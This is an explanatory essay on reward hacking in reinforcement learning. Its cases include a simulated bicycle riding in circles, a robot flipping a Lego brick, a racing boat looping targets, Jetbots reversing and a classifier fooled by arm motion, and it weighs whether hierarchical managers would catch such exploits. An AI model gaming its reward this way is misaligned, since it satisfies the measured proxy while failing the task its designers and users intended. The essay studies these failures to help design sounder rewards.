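In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Because the goal was so far away, its direction hardly changed during a lap, and the agent was rewarded for driving towards it for about half of every lap.

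This directional reward has no penalty for heading away from the goal, and that omission matters a great deal. Suppose a bicycle moves 1 metre per step, and its reward depends on the cosine of the angle between its heading and the direction of a distant goal. The table gives the average reward per step under several simple formulas, which are not Randløv and Alstrøm's.

| Reward | Straight towards the goal | In a circle |
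|---|---:|---:|
| Cosine, with negative values counted as 0 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary cosine | 1 | 0 |
| Cosine plus 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Metres gained towards the goal | 1 | 0 |

Riding straight earns the most in every row, but an agent may still learn to circle, because a beginner that tries to ride straight may fall off and a steady circle may be easier to balance. Under the first formula, 1,000 steps of circling earn about 318, while a straight ride that ends in a fall at step 200 earns only 200. Under the ordinary cosine, circling earns nothing, so the short straight ride is better. FuN's worker reward is an ordinary cosine, which gives it some protection against this exploit. The cosine plus 1 that Marzi and colleagues used for walking bodies gives less protection, because circling still earns half the maximum.

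Toryn Klassen's 2016 class slides on the shaping theorem of Ng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a short track. The move into the goal earns 100, and every other move earns −1. Adding a bonus of 3 for each earlier move towards the goal raises the reward for that move to 2, while a move back still earns −1. The agent can therefore earn 1 per round trip for as long as it stays away from the goal. If each move back also carries a penalty of 3, as the theorem requires, a round trip earns −2, as it did without the bonus.

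A directional reward can go wrong even when it takes speed into account. *Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial for the robot simulator Isaac Sim, trains small wheeled robots called Jetbots to drive in a commanded direction. If the reward added forward speed to a term for facing the right way, a robot driving at speed 2 at right angles to its command would earn more (2 + 0 = 2) than one driving at speed 0.5 in the right direction (0.5 + 1 = 1.5). The tutorial therefore multiplies the two terms, so that a robot has to both drive forward and face the right way.

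The Jetbots trained faster, but they learned to drive in reverse when a command pointed behind them. The reward multiplied forward speed by alignment, and both were negative. A robot reversing towards its target at speed 1 therefore earned $(-1)\times(-1)=1$, the same as one that had turned round and was driving normally. The tutorial acknowledges that this may be fine. It would be a problem for a robot whose only camera is at the front.

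Designers now try to anticipate such behaviour. *CycleRL* (2026) trains a bicycle controller in simulation for use on a real bicycle and gives a constant reward for every step on which the bicycle stays up. It puts larger weights on the rewards for following the commanded speed and heading, to prevent a policy that stands still. A precaution against an exploit is weaker evidence than an observed exploit, such as a bicycle riding in circles.

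### An upside-down brick

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov et al., 2017) describes a task in which a robot arm had to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. According to DeepMind (2020), the agent's reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm wasn't touching the brick. The agent flipped the brick over, which is much easier than picking it up and stacking it.

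If the two bricks are equally tall, flipping the red brick upside down on the table raises its bottom face to exactly the height that the designers wanted. That face is one brick above the table whether the brick is flipped or stacked. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe rewards as a kind of compression that can give very different behaviours the same score. They are writing mainly about language models, but their description fits this case well.

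A worker could also flip the brick instead of stacking it if its goal space contained only the height of that face. Changing from a distance reward to a goal-reached reward wouldn't prevent this, because the upside-down brick would be at distance 0 from the subgoal. Measuring the height of the brick's centre would distinguish the two outcomes, since the centre is half a brick above the table when the brick is flipped and one and a half bricks above it when the brick is stacked.

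A learned test of success can fail in a similar way. Victoria Krakovna's collection of reported exploits, *Specification Gaming Examples*, quotes a 2019 account by Singh of a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker. The robot's reward was the probability of success, as estimated by a classifier trained on images of the finished task. The robot found an odd way of moving its arm that made the classifier output a probability of 1.0 even though the task was unsolved. The classifier's training images had included no failures of that kind. A goal-reached reward would have the same flaw if its tolerance also accepted some states far from the goal.

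### Collecting the same milestone again

Milestone rewards are the closest thing a single-level agent has to subgoals. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* (Amodei and Clark, 2016) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that went in circles hitting the same targets and didn't finish the race. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses a racing agent that loops through checkpoints to illustrate the common mistake of misjudging how small rewards add up.

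An agent can earn far more by circling checkpoints than by finishing a race. Suppose finishing earns 100 and each checkpoint earns 5. An agent that finds a loop with three checkpoints and completes it every 20 steps earns 750 in 1,000 steps. Raising the reward for finishing to 500 would still leave the loop more rewarding, but rewarding each checkpoint only once would remove the incentive to repeat the loop.

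Robotics researchers ran into the same problem with rewards for handling objects. Matarić gave a robot extra reward for grasping a puck that it had to carry home, which made learning faster. But the robot could earn this reward repeatedly by picking up the puck and dropping it, so Matarić added a penalty for dropping it anywhere other than home. Reviewing this work in *Accelerating reinforcement learning on a robot by using subgoals*, van Vliet, Caarls and colleagues point out that a suitable penalty isn't always easy to find. Another solution is to give the agent a record of which subgoal it has reached.

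A worker can't start a loop like this by itself, because its manager chooses the subgoals.

### Whether a manager would have corrected the behaviour

A manager can help only if its own reward is sound. The boat exploited the game's own reward function by circling, and in a hierarchy that function would normally be the task reward. A manager trained on it would be rewarded for sending the worker round the same targets.

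In the bicycle and brick cases, the flawed reward was a proxy for the task. A manager rewarded only for reaching the goal or completing the stack would receive no reward when the worker rode in circles or flipped the brick. It would then have to find subgoals that led to better behavior, and whether it could do so depends on what its subgoals can express.

If subgoals in the brick task specify only the height of the brick's bottom face, the manager could ask for a height of two bricks. The worker would then have to lift the brick, because flipping it on the table can't raise that face high enough. But the manager still couldn't specify where the brick should come down, or which way up. In the bicycle task, pointing the worker in another direction might not help at all. If negative cosines count as 0, a worker riding in a steady circle receives an average reward of 0.32 per step for any fixed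 direction the manager chooses.

Changing the worker's reward would be more direct. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do this for single-level agents by asking for preferences between pairs of runs, one from the policy trained on the flawed reward and one from a reference policy. A neural network then learns a correction $g$, and the new reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with action $a$ is

$$\hat r_{\text{new}}(s,a,s')=\hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s')$$

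where $\hat r_{\text{proxy}}$ is the designer's original formula. When the original formula ranks a pair wrongly, training favours lowering the reward for the worse run over raising it for the better one. On a set of benchmarks known for reward exploits, this matched or beat every alternative they tested, including learning a whole reward from preferences, though the preferences came from a simulated judge.

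A manager has no equivalent of $g$. It can only stop asking for the height that makes the worker flip the brick.

This is all inferred from the formulas. The bicycle, brick and boat agents had no manager, so their behaviour is not evidence of how well a manager would have handled it. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. That is plausible, but it is a guess about an experiment with a different design.

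### How much a list of cases can reveal

*Specification Gaming Examples* contains several dozen cases and invites readers to submit more. It leaves out training runs in which the agent did what its designer wanted, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Fifty exploits would be much more alarming if they came from 100 projects than if they came from 100,000.

Published accounts favor the most striking cases, but they may also make such exploits seem much rarer than they are. A researcher who fixes a reward and publishes only the final version leaves no trace of the exploit. Randløv and Alstrøm mention the circles only in passing, as something that happened in their first experiments before they solved the task.

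Short retellings can also get the mechanism wrong. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the bicycle circled the goal, but Randløv and Alstrøm wrote that it circled the starting point. An agent that circles the goal has covered the distance but fails to finish, like a worker that hovers just outside its subgoal, whereas an agent that circles the start has made no progress. The list's entry for the Lego brick also differs from DeepMind's account. The list describes a reward for raising the bottom face above a threshold, which would make it a goal-reached reward, while DeepMind describes a reward for the height itself. Anyone counting cases by reward type would need to check the original experiments.

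### Real sensors and real joints

Physical robots add loopholes that a simulator may not have, because a reward on a real robot depends on its sensors. A programmer who posts as Custard Smingleigh connected a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, then rewarded it for speed and penalized it for hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it has no bumpers on the back and collisions there didn't lower the reward. This anecdote comes from a tweet quoted in *Specification Gaming Examples* and has no data behind it.

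There is little evidence from hierarchical agents on physical robots, and Gebauer and colleagues' real-world runs included no failures. An older study by Van Vliet and colleagues, done around 2010 at Delft University of Technology, describes in more detail what can go wrong. They believed they were the first to use Dietterich's MAXQ method on a real robot.

Their robot, Leo, is about half a metre tall. They fixed its torso to a stand and trained its left leg to step up onto a platform. Twenty times a second, the learned policy set the hip and knee motors each to one of five voltages. The reward was 100 for completing the step, with a penalty of 3.75 for every time step. To meet a subgoal, the toe had to reach a square 10 millimetres on each side, and its speed did not matter. Each subtask had an extra reward of 100 for reaching its square and a penalty of 100 if the leg left the region in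 which that subtask was allowed to run.

In simulation, two subgoals halved the time the leg needed to learn the step but made the final movement slower. The subgoals probably lay off the best path, so a leg that visited each one took a detour. Van Vliet and colleagues reduced this loss by letting the top level switch to the next subtask before the toe had reached the current square. They phased this in over the first 300 seconds, because interrupting a subtask too early would keep it from being learned. The leg could then take a more direct path, and its final performance almost matched that of a leg trained without subgoals.

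Van Vliet and colleagues also moved a single subgoal to four positions, with 100 simulated runs for each. The two positions furthest from the best path led to the slowest final movements. Only one of these two slowed learning significantly, and another position, further from the step than the original, made learning faster. They suggest that this position kept the foot from hitting the step as often. A subgoal can therefore be good for learning but bad for the finished movement. Allowing early switches improved the final result by roughly the same amount at every position.

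In these cases, the workers satisfied their subgoals, and the failures came from where the designers had placed those subgoals. Van Vliet and colleagues didn't test badly placed subgoals on the physical leg. They only compared using two subgoals with using none, averaging over 12 runs, which a software bug cut off after 13 minutes.

The real leg learned about as fast as the simulated one without subgoals, but more slowly with two subgoals. In the two-subgoal case, the researchers saw it shaking when it had almost reached a subgoal. They suspected sensor noise and backlash, the small amount of play between gears. On a leg 200 millimetres long, an error of one degree at the hip moves the foot by about 3.5 millimetres, a third of the width of the square.

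The rewards rule out the hovering exploit as an explanation for the shaking beside the target, despite the resemblance. The leg lost 3.75 per step, or 75 per second, so little more than a second of shaking cancelled the entire bonus for arriving. The worker had a strong incentive to reach the square but was too imprecise to do it. Van Vliet and colleagues concluded that subgoals shouldn't be too small for the robot's precision. On hardware, a tolerance tight enough to rule out sloppy arrivals may also be too tight for the robot to meet.

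In some of the runs that van Vliet and colleagues had to discard, the same leg did earn reward for a useless movement, kicking the robot's own behind. A step counted as complete when force sensors at the toe and heel both registered contact, and the toe sensor got stuck several times. Presumably the heel touched the body while the toe sensor was already reporting contact. That false signal completed the whole task, so a manager trained on the task reward would have received the same reward for the kick and had no reason to correct it.
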